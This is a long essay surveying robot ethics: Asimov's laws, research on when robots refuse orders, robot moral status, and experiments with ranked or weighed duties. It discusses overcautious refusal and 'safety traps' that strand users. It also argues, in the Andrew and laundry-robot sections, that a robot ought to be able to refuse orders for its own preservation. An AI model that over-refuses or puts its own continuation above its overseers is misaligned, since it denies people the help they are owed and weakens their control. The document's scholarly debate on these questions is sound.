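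They suggest a way for a robot to notice that its model is missing something. The robot obeys the first ten orders, for example, and checks for each one whether it would have followed that order if it had seen no others. A robot with a good model and a suitable method of estimation nearly always would have. If the robot often wouldn't have, it should abandon its model and obey. In the simulations, this helped the robots with missing features without making the others do worse. But it wouldn't help Maria, because each of her orders makes sense by itself, and the robot goes wrong only when it combines them.

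Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should one day decide intelligently when to obey, but that for now they must err on the side of obedience. The coffee example supports this advice, since the same ten orders could come from a careless person or from one whose reasons the robot can't see. It also suggests a remedy that the model leaves out, which is for the robot to ask, "Did you mean decaf?" The model doesn't help with conflicts between people, because it includes only one person. It doesn't help with unjust orders either, because it treats whatever that person values as good, so a robot that understood a burglar's goals would help him steal more effectively.

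### Five conditions for accepting an order

Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, set out to build a robot that could turn down an order and explain why. They list five conditions that an order must meet before a robot accepts it:

- Knowledge: the robot knows how to do the task.
- Capacity: it is physically able to do it.
- Goal priority and timing: it is able to do it right now.
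- Social role and obligation: its role obliges it to do this for the person asking.
- Normative permissibility: doing it would not violate any principle.

A robot asked to fetch a parcel might fail these conditions, in order, because it has never learned to use the lift, has a broken arm, is busy helping a patient, works for a different department, or would have to steal the parcel. The Second Law covers only part of the last condition, whether the task would cause harm.

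Their 2015 paper focuses on the last two conditions. The robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to pursue it and not permitted to leave it undone. Its obligations depend on who is speaking. A supervisor can order ordinary tasks, but only an administrator can order certain reserved ones. The robot is permitted to leave a goal undone if pursuing it might harm any agent, including the robot itself.

They demonstrated the system with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing on a table. It sat down and stood up when a man told it to. When he told it to walk forward, it checked its sonar, found that the table ended in front of it, and said it couldn't because there was no support ahead. He repeated the order, and it objected that this was unsafe. He then promised to catch it. The robot said "Okay", and when he gave the order again, it walked forward. In other demonstrations it refused to walk into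 an obstacle or to obey someone who lacked the right role.

IEEE Spectrum notes that this switches Asimov's Second and Third Laws, because the robot refuses an order that would damage it. That seems an improvement, since the man may not have noticed the edge, and the refusal gave him a chance to think again. But the robot's rules allow exceptions, and his promise to catch it was enough to create one. A liar could have got past the refusal just as easily, which matters more if somebody else is in danger.

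The demonstration shows only that the parts can work together, which is all Briggs and Scheutz claim. They wrote the harm rules by hand for particular hazards. Their definition of "unsafe" covers anything that might *possibly* harm an agent, so with enough harm rules it would become as unworkable as a ban on every risk of injury. The published rules also don't cover what to do if two supervisors give opposite orders.

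### Newer work on refusal

Mirsky (2025) argues in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* that robots should consider the plan behind an order as well as the order itself. Her model is the guide dog, which refuses to step into the road when it sees a car that its handler can't see. If a guide robot finds that the next turn is safe but the route leads to a crossing its handler can't manage, it should immediately propose another route to his destination. The robot has to know its standing goals, understand the order, infer the plan, check the plan against those goals, and then suggest an alternative, ask a question or, if necessary, override the order.

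A robot rewarded only for preventing harm may leave its owner stranded. In *The Intelligent Disobedience Game*, Hornig and Mirsky (2026) model a person who proposes actions and a robot that can only obey or disobey. The robot gains a point for blocking a harmful action and loses one for blocking a harmless one. They identify "safety traps", situations in which no available action reaches the goal and every harmless action leads to another safety trap. For example, if a blind man were on a traffic island where the cars never stop, his robot would gain a point each time it refused to cross, but he would remain stuck there.

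Hornig and Mirsky argue that if a safe route to the goal exists, the best play by both sides will reach it, so the robot needs no reward for getting the person there. But they assume that the surroundings never change and that the robot always recognises danger. In practice, it would be wiser to give the robot some reward for getting the person to the goal, so that it looks for a safe route, such as a footbridge.

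Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, tested the effects of obedience in a simulation in which people sometimes give dangerous orders. A robot that always complied caused an accident on 70.2 per cent of the risky orders. One that refused whenever the estimated risk passed a fixed limit caused accidents on 25.8 per cent, and one that learned by trial and error did so on 0.5 per cent. These rates depend on how dangerous the simulated world was made. The learning robot also refused nearly twice as often as the one with the fixed limit (19.2 times per run against 10.6), and a smaller share of its refusals were justified (78 per cent against 91). When a learning robot could not ask for clarification or propose alternatives, its score for refusing the right orders fell from 0.81 to 0.46 out of 1.

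They also asked 54 people, mostly young and living in Ukraine, to rate robots in short written scenarios. On a seven-point scale of trust, robots that obeyed averaged 2.84, those that refused while expressing concern averaged 6.11, and those that refused and suggested something safer averaged 6.20. This suggests that people don't trust a robot less for a sensible refusal. But every scenario involved a clearly risky request, so we can't tell from the ratings how people would feel about Maria's robot, which refuses when it shouldn't.

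Because robots will sometimes refuse wrongly, Slavkovik and colleagues argue that people must be able to overrule some refusals. In their scheme, nobody can overrule a robot that refuses because the task is impossible or would endanger others. The user can overrule a refusal that protects only himself. Refusals that protect the robot or its work schedule give way in an emergency. (They say that Briggs and Scheutz overlooked the robot's own schedule, but the condition about goal priority and timing seems to cover it.)

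Letting people accept risks to themselves respects their right to run their own lives, but the First Law does not allow it. Yet Slavkovik and colleagues also say that a blind man should not be able to order his robot guide dog into the path of a car. The two claims are consistent if he can overrule the dog only once he knows about the car, since people can't accept a risk they don't know about. The robot therefore has to give its reasons before anyone can overrule it.

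Slavkovik and colleagues would also let users overrule refusals made on legal or moral grounds, after a structured dialogue, if the users understand what they are doing and accept liability for it. This seems right for a passenger who needs his robot taxi to make an illegal U-turn to reach a hospital. But another of their examples is a robot that refuses to send phishing emails, which trick people into giving away passwords or money. A fraudster who didn't expect to be caught would happily accept liability, and his victims might never get their money back. Slavkovik and colleagues let no user overrule a refusal that protects workers near a dangerous machine, partly because the workers haven't agreed to the risk. The people on the fraudster's mailing list haven't agreed to the risk either, so no user should be able to overrule a refusal that protects them.

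## Whom the laws protect and whom they bind

A robot needs some way of telling who counts as a human being, and whoever supplies it decides whom the First Law protects. They also decide whose orders the robot must obey, because the Second Law uses the term "human being" too.

### Who counts as a human being

In *Robots and Empire*, the novel that introduced the Zeroth Law, the people of the planet Solaria have told their robots that only those who speak with a Solarian accent are human. When visitors from other worlds land, the robots attack them. The robots break no law as they understand it, because the Solarians have changed only the definition of "human."

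People have done much the same to one another. The computer scientist James Gips asks who has counted as a person over the centuries. His list in *Towards the Ethical Robot* includes women, strangers, people of other races and religions, people in terminal comas, fetuses, whales and robots. He also gives a general formula for theories that judge an act by its results:

Σ wᵢpᵢ

Here *pᵢ* measures how well off person *i* would be, and *wᵢ* is how much that person counts. A utilitarian gives everyone the same weight, while an egoist gives himself a weight of 1 and everyone else 0. The Solarians gave all foreigners a weight of 0. Their robots could calculate the total correctly and still kill a visitor, because the visitor's death would not change it.

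Robots might also redefine "human being" themselves. In Asimov's "—That Thou Art Mindful of Him" (1974), a company asks two advanced robots, George Nine and George Ten, how a robot should choose between orders from different people. They decide that it should judge people by their mind, character and knowledge, regardless of appearance. Each then names the other as the best qualified by this standard. They conclude that they are human beings under the laws, and better ones than biological humans.

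Part of their reasoning is sound, since a person's looks have nothing to do with whether his orders are sensible. But they wrongly use a test of who should give orders to decide who deserves protection. A surgeon has more authority in an operating theatre than the baby on the table, but no stronger claim not to be injured. The mistake is easy to make because Asimov's laws use "human being" both for those who give orders and for those who must be protected.

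A biological definition, such as anyone born of human parents, would stop both the Georges and the Solarians, but a robot would still have to apply it from across a room. Many robots have detected people by indirect signs such as heat and movement, and such a robot might mistake a man asleep under a thick blanket for part of the bed. When in doubt, a robot should treat the shape as human under the First Law, because protecting a mannequin by mistake does little harm. It should be much stricter when deciding whose orders to obey.

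Even a perfect test would leave animals out. An owner could order a robot to drown a litter of kittens, and the laws would give it no ground to refuse. If distressing people counts as harming them, the laws might protect some animals, but only those whose suffering somebody hears about. By contrast, the draft Montréal Declaration of 2017, reprinted in Robohub's *A round up of robotics and AI ethics* (2018), says that AI development should promote the well-being of all sentient creatures, meaning those that can feel.

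One could add a law against harming animals and rank it between the First and the Second. A robot could then pull a dog off a child, but it would refuse an order to drown kittens. It would also refuse to set a mousetrap in a bakery, so the new law would need exceptions, as the ban on injuring people does.

### The robot who could not resist

The laws give robots less protection than animals would want, since a robot's only protection is its own duty to preserve itself, which ranks last. The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson argues in *Asimov's "Three Laws of Robotics" and Machine Metaethics* that this makes the laws unacceptable, whether or not robots have moral standing. She bases her argument on Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976).

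Andrew, the hero of "The Bicentennial Man", begins as a servant in the Martin household. He carves a pendant for the youngest daughter, whom he calls Little Miss, and shows a gift for woodwork. With her help he wins the right to earn money from it, and then his freedom. A judge rules that nobody may deny freedom to a being whose mind is advanced enough to understand and want it. Even after he is freed, Andrew must still follow the Three Laws.

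One day some bullies meet him on his way to the library. They order him to take off his clothes, which he has only recently begun to wear, and then decide to take him apart. One of them asks whether he will let them, and another answers, "How can he stop us?" He can't, because a forceful enough order not to resist would make the Second Law override the Third. He also can't fight them off, because he might hurt them and break the First. Little Miss's son rescues him just in time.

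To decide whether the laws wrong Andrew, Anderson applies the tests that philosophers have proposed for moral standing or rights:

- Sentience, the ability to suffer and feel pleasure (Jeremy Bentham and Peter Singer). Andrew says he enjoys woodwork because it makes the circuits of his brain flow more easily, and he quivers as he lies in front of the bullies.
- Self-consciousness (Kant). When a robot surgeon objects that it must not inflict damage, Andrew replies that this applies to human beings and that he too is a robot.
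- The ability to want what a right would secure (Michael Tooley). Andrew tells the court that he wishes for freedom.
- Moral agency (Tibor Machan). Andrew finds creative ways to follow the laws, which suggests that he acts intentionally and could have done otherwise.
- Personhood (Mary Anne Warren), which adds emotion, reason and communication to the qualities above. Andrew shows little emotion until he dies whispering "Little Miss".

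Anderson objects that Machan's test would deny rights to small children, who have rights before they have duties. She also gives little weight to emotion, because it often stops people from acting well. But she thinks Andrew passes most, if not all, of these tests, and concludes that it is wrong to make him live by the Three Laws.

She seems right about Andrew, but Asimov could tell his readers what Andrew was like, whereas we would have to find out whether a real robot had feelings. Little Miss argues that she doesn't know what her father feels either, so it should be enough that Andrew reacts as people do. But a doll that says "ouch" also reacts as people do, and Little Miss has good reason to think her father feels pain, because he has a nervous system like hers and nobody built him to cry out. Anderson accepts that sceptics could always say a robot's makers had programmed it to talk about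 its feelings.

*Robots with Moral Status?* (2022) proposes a test based on interests and stresses that consciousness and sentience are different. A robot might have experiences, such as seeing the colour red, without finding any of them pleasant or unpleasant. Such a robot would be conscious but not sentient, and it is unclear what we could do that would be bad for it.

A defender of the laws could blame the bullies. In a note to the journal version of her paper, *Asimov's "three laws of robotics" and machine metaethics* (2007), Anderson grants that the laws do not strictly permit people to do anything, but she thinks they still encourage a permissive attitude when no other rule governs how people treat robots. Legislators in the story eventually pass a weak law against ordering robots to harm themselves. Such a law might deter some bullies, but a robot that met bullies who ignored it would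 still have to lie there and let them dismantle it. If Andrew has moral standing, he should be able to refuse and walk away, which would require someone to change the laws in his brain.

Anderson also reads the story as Asimov's rejection of his laws, a claim she repeats in *The Unacceptability of Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics* (2011). That is probably too strong, because five years after the story appeared, Asimov wrote in *COMPUTE!* that the laws were the only way for rational people to deal with robots. He may have thought that they suited most robots and that Andrew had outgrown them.

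### Does cruelty to robots make people cruel?

Anderson argues that the laws are unacceptable even if robots have no moral standing, and she bases her argument on Kant's lectures on animals. Kant thought that people have no duties to animals themselves, but that a person who is cruel to animals "becomes hard also in his dealings with men". He said that a master should keep an old dog that has served him faithfully, because the dog's service is like a human servant's and rewarding it helps the master fulfil his duties to people.

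Applied to robots, the argument runs as follows:

1. People who mistreat beings that resemble human beings become more likely to mistreat human beings.
2. Robots like Andrew resemble human beings in how they look or behave.
3. The Three Laws allow people to mistreat such robots.
4. The laws therefore make people more likely to mistreat one another.

Anderson claims only that if robots lack moral standing, we still have a reason to treat them respectfully. She does not say that Kant was right to deny it to animals. Her conclusion is also modest, because Kant let people use animals for their own purposes, and by the same argument they could still order robots to do the laundry.

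The first premise is a claim about human psychology, and the only evidence Anderson gives for it is the story. She points out that the bullies go on to call Andrew's rescuer "pudgy". But men who threaten strangers on the road were probably already rude. Evidence about cruelty to animals has the same problem. If people who torture cats are more often violent towards people, the cruelty may have made them violent, or a violent temperament may explain both. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by asking a random half of a group to mistreat a robot and then comparing how the two halves treated people.

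Even good evidence about animals might not apply to robots, because someone who hurts a cat has to ignore real pain, while someone who kicks a robot may know that it feels none. Violent video games raise a similar question. After decades of research, psychologists still disagree about whether these games make players even slightly more aggressive.

The premise is more plausible for young children and for very lifelike robots, and it may justify some easy precautions. In *Robots Should Be Slaves* (2010), the computer scientist Joanna Bryson suggests that a robot could detect and report mistreatment, and perhaps avoid whoever was responsible until its owner knew. Asimov would have to limit the Second Law to allow this, but nobody would have to decide whether the robot had feelings. Makers could also stop giving robots human faces, which would weaken the second premise.

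### Servants by design

Gips dismissed the Three Laws as "laws for slaves." He wanted robots to behave more like equals and more like ethical people. In *Robots, Slaves, and the Paradox of the Human Condition*, the philosopher Paul Richard Blum likens the Three Laws specifically to the slave laws of the British colonies in America, which kept slavery working by confining slaves to their place.

Gips's remark counts against the laws only if robots are beings that we can wrong. The colonists had to enforce their laws with whips and patrols because slaves could run away. Asimov's engineers build the laws into the brain, so a robot like Andrew has even less chance of escape. But being unable to escape does not show that a robot can be wronged, since a washing machine cannot escape either and nobody pities it.

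Bryson defends robot slavery on the ground that robots are not people. By "slaves" she means servants that people own. She thinks servants are useful as long as nobody treats a human being as less than human, and that a robot can be a servant without being a person. When she worked on a humanoid robot in the 1990s, many colleagues told her that it would be unethical to unplug it, although it did not work.

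Bryson thinks mistakes like this do harm. People may give machines time and affection that they could have given one another. Companies may also let machines take over responsibilities that machines cannot meet. Her example is an unstaffed railway station at six on a Sunday morning, where nobody apologises or finds you a taxi to the airport when the train fails to stop.

Bryson agrees with Anderson that nobody should own a being like Andrew. In *clones should not be slaves* (2015), she argues that people will own whatever they manufacture, so they should not manufacture moral subjects. She concludes that robot makers have a duty to build robots to which people owe nothing. In her view, they should back up each robot's memories elsewhere and mass-produce its body, so that no one has to hesitate between saving a person and saving a robot from a fire. They should also give it no capacity to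 suffer.

This is good advice if makers know how to follow it. Copying a robot's memories can save them from a fire, but the fire will still hurt the robot if it can feel pain. Anderson fears that nobody can show that a robot has feelings, and if so, it may be just as hard to show that it has none. Bryson is fairly confident because designers choose a robot's goals, and she doubts that making one suffer is technically plausible.

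The philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza are more cautious. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* (2015), they recommend that makers avoid building AIs whose moral status is unclear. They also want an AI's design to prompt reactions from users that fit its real status. That would rule out giving a sad face to a machine without feelings, or housing one that suffers in a blank metal box. Schwitzgebel and Garza think people who create a being with moral standing owe it more than they would owe a human stranger, much as parents owe more to their own children.

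Steve Petersen, another philosopher, denies that robot servants must lack moral standing. In *Designing People to Serve*, he imagines a "Person-o-Matic" that can build a person, out of metal or flesh, with any inborn desires we choose. It could make a robot that gets as much pleasure from clean, folded laundry as we get from a good meal. Petersen argues that making this robot may be permissible, even though it would be a person in the full moral sense. We didn't choose the desires evolution gave us either, and a Labrador bred to love fetching still really wants to fetch and is happier when it does.

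Petersen replies to three objections. The first is that the robot lacks autonomy, or control over its own life. He answers that it is as free as a human born with a strong love of sculpture, since both can reflect on what they want. He adds that its owner does not treat it *merely* as a means, because doing the laundry is one of the robot's own ends.

Others object that the robot's life would be unfulfilling. Petersen replies that the laundry robot has lost nothing, because if the makers had pressed a different button and made a robot that loved sculpture, it would have been a different robot. He accepts that creating the sculptor might be better if we could create only one of them. But he thinks it is permissible to add a worthwhile life to the world even when a better one is possible. Otherwise humans would have to stop having children once the machine could make people with better lives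 than ours.

Petersen also considers a version of Kant's worry, that owners will begin to expect the same service from people who dislike doing laundry. He answers that we don't assume everyone likes haggis just because some people do. Children who grew up with such robots might even learn how widely tastes can differ.

These replies are better than one might expect, but they do not defend the Three Laws. Petersen says that if the robot reasoned its way out of its love of laundry, it would be wrong to make it carry on, as the Second Law would. He also thinks it would be wrong to design a person who craved tasks that were dangerous to itself, while the Second Law makes a robot destroy itself if anyone orders it to. He admits that he sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy" about the whole idea.

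Schwitzgebel and Garza offer an explanation for that feeling in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom* (2020). They say that an AI deserving as much moral consideration as a human being should have self-respect and the freedom to explore values its makers did not give it. They worry most about the temptation to create such beings with a desire to sacrifice themselves cheerfully for their creators. Schwitzgebel has since applied this view to Klara, the devoted robot companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun*. Klara does not resent her place or want her freedom, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with building someone like her.

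Petersen could answer that we admire a mother who gladly risks her life for her child, and nobody accuses her of lacking self-respect. But she knows that her life matters as much as anyone else's, and she would not give it up to save her child a walk to the shops. A robot that would give up its life for so little does not understand its own worth, because its makers designed it not to. This seems a real objection to the laundry robot only if it would also let itself be scrapped to make room for a newer model, since a robot that loved laundry but refused to die for it would have all the self-respect it needed.

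Under this solution, a being free to explore other values may choose bad ones, and people would have given up the control that the Second Law was meant to secure. That is a strong reason to take Bryson's advice and not build such beings, at least for now. Anderson herself says in the interview *Towards Moral Machines* (2021) that we need not worry about respecting machines' autonomy until they show the qualities of full ethical agents. Until then, she thinks it appropriate for them to serve human beings "and, perhaps, animals as well".

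### Rules for makers and owners

If today's robots are not moral agents, it seems odd to give them laws. Bryson points out that nobody expects moral decisions from a dishwasher, and she doesn't think a gun becomes a moral agent when someone makes it mobile and autonomous. Its operator is to blame for the damage it does, or its manufacturer if it was badly made. Several writers have therefore replaced Asimov's laws with rules that mostly bind people.

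The American engineers Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three laws of "responsible robotics" in 2009. A year later, a group of experts drafted five principles for Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), which funds scientific research. The legal scholar Frank Pasquale added four laws in his book *New Laws of Robotics* (2020). The table compares them with Asimov's clauses and takes the wording of the first two sets from Robohub.

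| Asimov | Murphy and Woods | EPSRC principles | Pasquale |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot may not injure a human being | People may not deploy a robot unless it and the people working with it meet the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics | Makers should not design robots solely or mainly to kill or harm, except for national security, and should assure their safety and security | Robots should not intensify arms races |
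| or, through inaction, let one come to harm | No separate duty | No separate duty | No separate duty |
| A robot must obey human beings | A robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles | People should design and operate robots to comply with laws and rights, including privacy, as far as practicable | Robots should complement professionals, not replace them |
| A robot must protect its own existence | A robot needs enough autonomy to protect itself, provided it hands over control smoothly | No counterpart | No counterpart |
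| No counterpart | No counterpart | Robots should not deceive vulnerable users, and someone must be legally responsible for each robot | Robots should not pass themselves off as human, and must show who made, controls and owns them |

The ban on injuring people becomes a standard for design and use. This avoids having to get a robot to understand harm, but the EPSRC's exception for national security would let a government build robots to bomb people. Pasquale's rule against arms races addresses a danger that Asimov's laws don't cover, since two countries could ruin themselves buying robots that never injured anybody.

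None of the three sets has a general duty to rescue. A delivery robot could roll past a patient who had collapsed in a hospital corridor without breaking an EPSRC principle, provided its makers had designed it safely. Murphy and Woods's first law might require the robot to raise the alarm, if the highest professional standards include that duty for hospital robots. This is better than a duty that never ends, but it leaves the decision about whether robots must help almost entirely to whoever writes the standards.

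Murphy and Woods let a robot ignore a hacker's orders or ask for a superior's confirmation, because an order's authority depends on the role of the person giving it. The EPSRC principles contain no duty to obey. Unlike the Second Law, they would give a robot's makers a reason to have it refuse illegal orders.

Murphy and Woods also change the purpose of self-preservation. They want a robot to protect itself in ways that help people keep or regain control, for example by returning home if it loses its radio signal. The robot may sometimes have to act before anyone can take over, because a distant operator is too slow to make it duck. An aircraft's software may even override its pilot for a moment. Pasquale's first law protects people's jobs, which Asimov's laws do not mention. A robot that took a nurse's job would not injure her in Asimov's sense unless losing a job counts as harm.

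These rules make it clearer than Asimov's laws do who is responsible for an accident. Murphy and Woods add that robots should carry recorders, like the black boxes in aircraft, so that investigators can find out what went wrong. But the rules can't replace Asimov's laws as instructions for a machine, because making the manufacturer responsible doesn't settle what a car should do when a child runs into the road. The manufacturer still has to build in some response, and "the highest standards" will help only if somebody has already worked out what they require.

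They also assume that robots are not the kind of being Anderson describes. The EPSRC principles call robots "products" and "manufactured artefacts", which is surely true of delivery robots and dishwashers. It would also be true of Andrew, since a factory made him, but that would not settle whether he could suffer. If makers ever build someone like him, a rule that treats him only as a product would deny him protection because of where he came from, much as the Solarians denied it to their visitors.

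## The fixed order of the laws

Andrew lay still for the bullies because obedience outranks self-preservation, although they only wanted some fun and he stood to lose his life. This is lexical priority, a ranking in which a higher rule always wins, even when far more is at stake under a lower one. The name comes from dictionaries, where "azure" comes before "baby" because of its first letter, and later letters matter only when the first ones are the same. Likewise, a robot consults the Second Law only if the First Law doesn't favour either of its options.

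The ranking suited Asimov's robots because it always settles which law a robot should follow when two conflict. It also spares the robot some difficult comparisons, such as how many disobeyed orders are as bad as a broken arm.

A program can follow such a ranking quite easily. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) demonstrates this with a ranking that puts people above robots. The program predicts what each possible action would do to every person and robot nearby and gives each result a number, for example 0 for safety, 4 for a collision and 10 for a fall into a hole. It first selects the actions with the lowest total for people, then, from those, the ones with the lowest total for robots. It therefore rejects an action that is even slightly worse for people, however much that action would help robots.

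Because the order is fixed, a robot must put avoiding even a minor injury ahead of carrying out an important order. Suppose an archivist tells a robot to carry the only copy of a medieval chronicle out of a flooding basement. A visitor is standing on the narrow stairs, and the robot would graze his elbow if it squeezed past. Most people would squeeze past and apologise. The robot must wait for him to move, even if the water reaches the chronicle first.

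A defender of the ranking could say that losing the chronicle would harm historians. The harms on both sides would then fall under the First Law, so the order of the laws would no longer settle the conflict between them.

A designer could instead give each kind of harm a weight and add up the results. Dennis and colleagues point out that suitable weights can reproduce the effect of a ranking. If harms are scored 0, 4 or 10, the smallest difference an action can make to a person is 4 and the largest it can make to the robot is 10. Counting harm to the person three times as much ensures that it always outweighs harm to the robot, by at least 12 to 10. If the scale also included a graze, scored 0.01, the weight would have to be more than 1,000 to give the same guarantee. With a weight of 3, the robot could graze someone to avoid its own destruction. Asimov's ranking forbids this, but many owners,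 and perhaps the person grazed, would approve.

### Two pulls in "Runaround"

*Runaround* (Asimov, 1942), the story that first stated the laws in full, already departs from a strict ranking. Two engineers, Gregory Powell and Mike Donovan, are at a station on Mercury where the equipment that protects them from the sun is failing, and they need selenium to repair it. Donovan tells the robot Speedy to fetch some from a pool 17 miles away, but five hours later Speedy has not come back. Donovan tracks him by radio and finds that he has circled the pool four times in two hours. When the men ride out to him on two older robots, he recites Gilbert and Sullivan and runs away.

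Powell works out why Speedy is circling the pool. Each law sets up a "potential" in a robot's brain, and the strongest potential wins. Speedy is an expensive model with a strengthened Third Law, and Donovan gave him the order casually, so its potential is weak. Carbon monoxide near the pool attacks iron, so the danger to Speedy grows as he approaches. He circles at the distance where the two potentials are equal.

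For example, suppose the order pulls Speedy towards the pool with a constant strength of 4. The danger pushes him away with a strength of 10 at the pool, and this falls by 2 with every mile. The push and the pull are equal 3 miles out. The push is stronger if he goes closer and the pull is stronger if he goes further away, so he always returns to that distance. An urgent order with a strength of 11 would have taken him to the pool. The casual order would have done the same if his makers had left the Third Law weaker, with a push of 3 at most.

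The men first try to drive Speedy back by throwing jars of oxalic acid, which gives off carbon monoxide in the heat. If this adds 2 to the push, the point of balance moves out to 4 miles. Speedy retreats but drifts back as the gas disperses. Powell realises that changing either potential only moves the point of balance, so he walks out into sunlight that will soon kill him and calls for help. The First Law overrides the other two, and Speedy carries him into the shade. Donovan then orders Speedy to get selenium from another pool no matter what, and he returns in 42 minutes.

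Under a strict ranking, the Second Law would have overridden the Third however casually Donovan gave the order. Speedy would have gone straight into the gas and either fetched the selenium or corroded on the way. In the story, the Second and Third Laws vary in strength from case to case, and only the First Law always takes priority. Donovan had told Speedy only that they needed some selenium. If he had added that two men would die without it, the First Law would presumably have sent Speedy to the pool at once.

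Weighing protects an expensive robot from a careless order, as the makers wanted, so the story doesn't show that weighing is worse than ranking. Speedy gets stuck because he compares the two forces afresh at every step and never notices that he is getting nowhere. Clarke likens him to Buridan's ass, the donkey that starves between two equally attractive meals. In *The Robots of Dawn* (1983), Asimov has a robot with two equally bad options pick one at random and then follow it "unquestioningly". Sticking to a choice would have ended Speedy's circling, whereas a random step towards the pool would only have met a stronger push back.

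### When one law pulls both ways

Ranking the laws doesn't help when the same law supports both options. For example, two people may be in equal danger when the robot can reach only one. Clarke adds the case of a man who threatens to kill himself unless the robot injures somebody else. Whatever the robot does, someone may come to harm, which the First Law forbids.

Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) gave a real robot a problem of this kind in *Towards an Ethical Robot*. They used e-pucks, small wheeled robots, in an arena of 2.2 by 1.8 metres. One robot, called A after Asimov, had to reach a goal without entering a "hole", a 60-centimetre square that existed only in software. Another robot, H, stood in for a human. H could avoid obstacles but headed straight for the hole, which it could not detect.

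Every half second, a laptop linked to A simulated about 30 possible next actions for A and predicted how each would affect both robots over the next 10 seconds. If H was equally safe whatever A did, A took a safe route to its goal. Otherwise, A chose the action that was safest for H, even if this put A at risk. Winfield and colleagues explain the rule with an example in which a low-speed collision has a danger score of 4 and a fall into the hole has a score of 10, so the robot should bump into a person if nothing else will keep her out of the hole. The rule therefore scores the harm a robot does and the harm it allows on a single scale, which fits the First Law's equal ranking of the two.

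With one H-robot in danger, A succeeded in every run. It drove into H's path, H swerved to avoid it and missed the hole, and A went on to its goal. (A person might not swerve so obligingly.) Then the experimenters added a second H-robot, heading for the hole from the same distance. Over 33 runs, the results were:

| H-robots saved | Runs | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 3 | 9% |
| One | 16 | 48% |
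| Neither | 14 | 42% |

Winfield (2014) writes in *On internal models, part 2*, a blog post about the experiment, that A clearly had time to save one of the two robots in danger. The videos showed why it often failed. A sometimes "dithers", starting towards one robot, then noticing the other, changing course and reaching neither. Its program kept no record of its previous choice, so it could reverse its decision every half second. When A did save a robot, it was partly by luck, because the robots never started at exactly the same place or moment, so one danger could show up slightly before the other.

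Winfield and colleagues deliberately left out a rule for breaking ties because they thought it should rest on ethical grounds, not engineering ones. This is a good reason not to let engineers alone decide whether a robot should save a child before an adult. But the two H-robots were alike, and recognizing that saving either is better than saving neither requires no training in ethics. A could have picked one at random and stuck with it until that robot was safe, which is Asimov's remedy in *The Robots of Dawn*.

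The later program by Dennis and colleagues handles some of these conflicts by adding up the harm to everyone of the same rank, so it chooses an action that saves two people over one that saves only one of them. If the totals are equal, it picks the action that brings the robot closest to its own destination, so the robot would save whichever person was more conveniently placed. This would stop the dithering if the robot kept to its choice, though the person left behind might think a random choice fairer.

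### Duties without a fixed order

In 2017, Vanderelst and Winfield knew of only one other project that had given real robots moral principles, however limited. It was the work of the computer scientist Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, the philosopher who rejects the Three Laws because of what happens to Andrew. The Andersons started from the ethics of W. D. Ross instead of ranking a robot's duties.

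Ross argued in *The Right and the Good* (1930) that we have several basic duties and that none of them always comes first. He listed keeping promises, making amends, gratitude, justice, helping others, improving ourselves and not injuring people. Each is a prima facie duty, which holds unless a stronger duty outweighs it in a given case. *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010) gives the example of a trivial promise, which you should break if doing so would prevent a lot of harm. A robot with Ross's duties would weigh an injury against what it would save, so it could graze the visitor's elbow to save the chronicle but not break his arm to save a newspaper.

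Prima facie duties can also help where the Three Laws leave a tie. If two residents of a care home ask a robot for the television remote at the same time, the Second Law requires it to obey both. In an example from Anderson and Anderson, the robot gives the remote to one resident because the other watched her favourite programme the day before. The robot can do this because fairness is one of its duties.

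But Ross had no formula for deciding which duty is stronger. He thought people had to judge each case, and a robot can't do that unless somebody supplies a method. The Andersons let a program learn a method from verdicts on particular cases.

They began with a problem health workers often face. A patient has refused a treatment, and the worker must either accept this or try again to change his mind. The worker has three duties: to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm and to do good. The program scores each option on each duty from −2 (serious violation) to +2 (greatest fulfilment).

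Suppose a man refuses an antibiotic that would almost certainly cure a potentially fatal infection. In one version, he refuses because a friend has wrongly told him that antibiotics are poisonous. In the other, he understands the facts and refuses because of a lifelong religious conviction. The scores below are illustrative.

| Reason for refusing | Option | Autonomy | Avoiding harm | Doing good | Total |
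|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False belief | Try again | −1 | +2 | +2 | +3 |
| False belief | Accept | +1 | −2 | −2 | −3 |
| Conviction | Try again | −2 | +2 | +2 | +2 |
| Conviction | Accept | +2 | −2 | −2 | −2 |

With this scale, the Andersons counted 18 possible cases of the dilemma. They gave the program the correct answers to four of them, and the same four with the options reversed as examples of wrong answers. The program started with a rule that any option could beat any other, and narrowed it until it fitted all the right answers and none of the wrong ones.

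Its rule was that a health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if accepting it would either violate the duty to avoid harm, even slightly, or seriously violate the duty to do good. The rule also gave the answers the Andersons expected in the other 14 cases.

On this rule, the worker should try again with the man who thinks antibiotics are poisonous, because his choice rests on a mistake and accepting it would do serious harm. She should accept the refusal of the man with the religious conviction, although he may die. If she added up the scores, she would press him too, because trying again has the higher total in both versions. The program has therefore learned something other than addition. It gives a fully autonomous refusal priority however bad the result, which brings back a limited form of lexical priority, this time derived from the verdicts on cases.

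Anderson and Anderson then put a principle of this kind into a Nao, the humanoid robot model that Briggs and Scheutz used, to remind patients to take their medicine. A doctor enters the time of the dose, how much harm missing it could do, how much good taking it could do, and how long each effect would take. If missing a heart pill could do harm of 2 after four hours, for example, the robot might raise its harm score by 0.5 an hour. It reminds the patient once the scores make a reminder preferable to silence, and emails the doctor only when the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit. The robot would therefore interrupt a patient less over a skipped vitamin tablet than over a skipped heart pill.

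One objection is that the program inherits the experts' views. It learned to accept religious refusals because the experts accepted them, and paternalistic verdicts would have trained it to keep pressing every patient who refused. The Andersons took the verdicts from a published discussion of similar cases and assumed that other specialists in medical ethics would agree. People also chose the three duties and decided what counts as a 2, so the program could not detect a missing duty, such as fairness to other patients.

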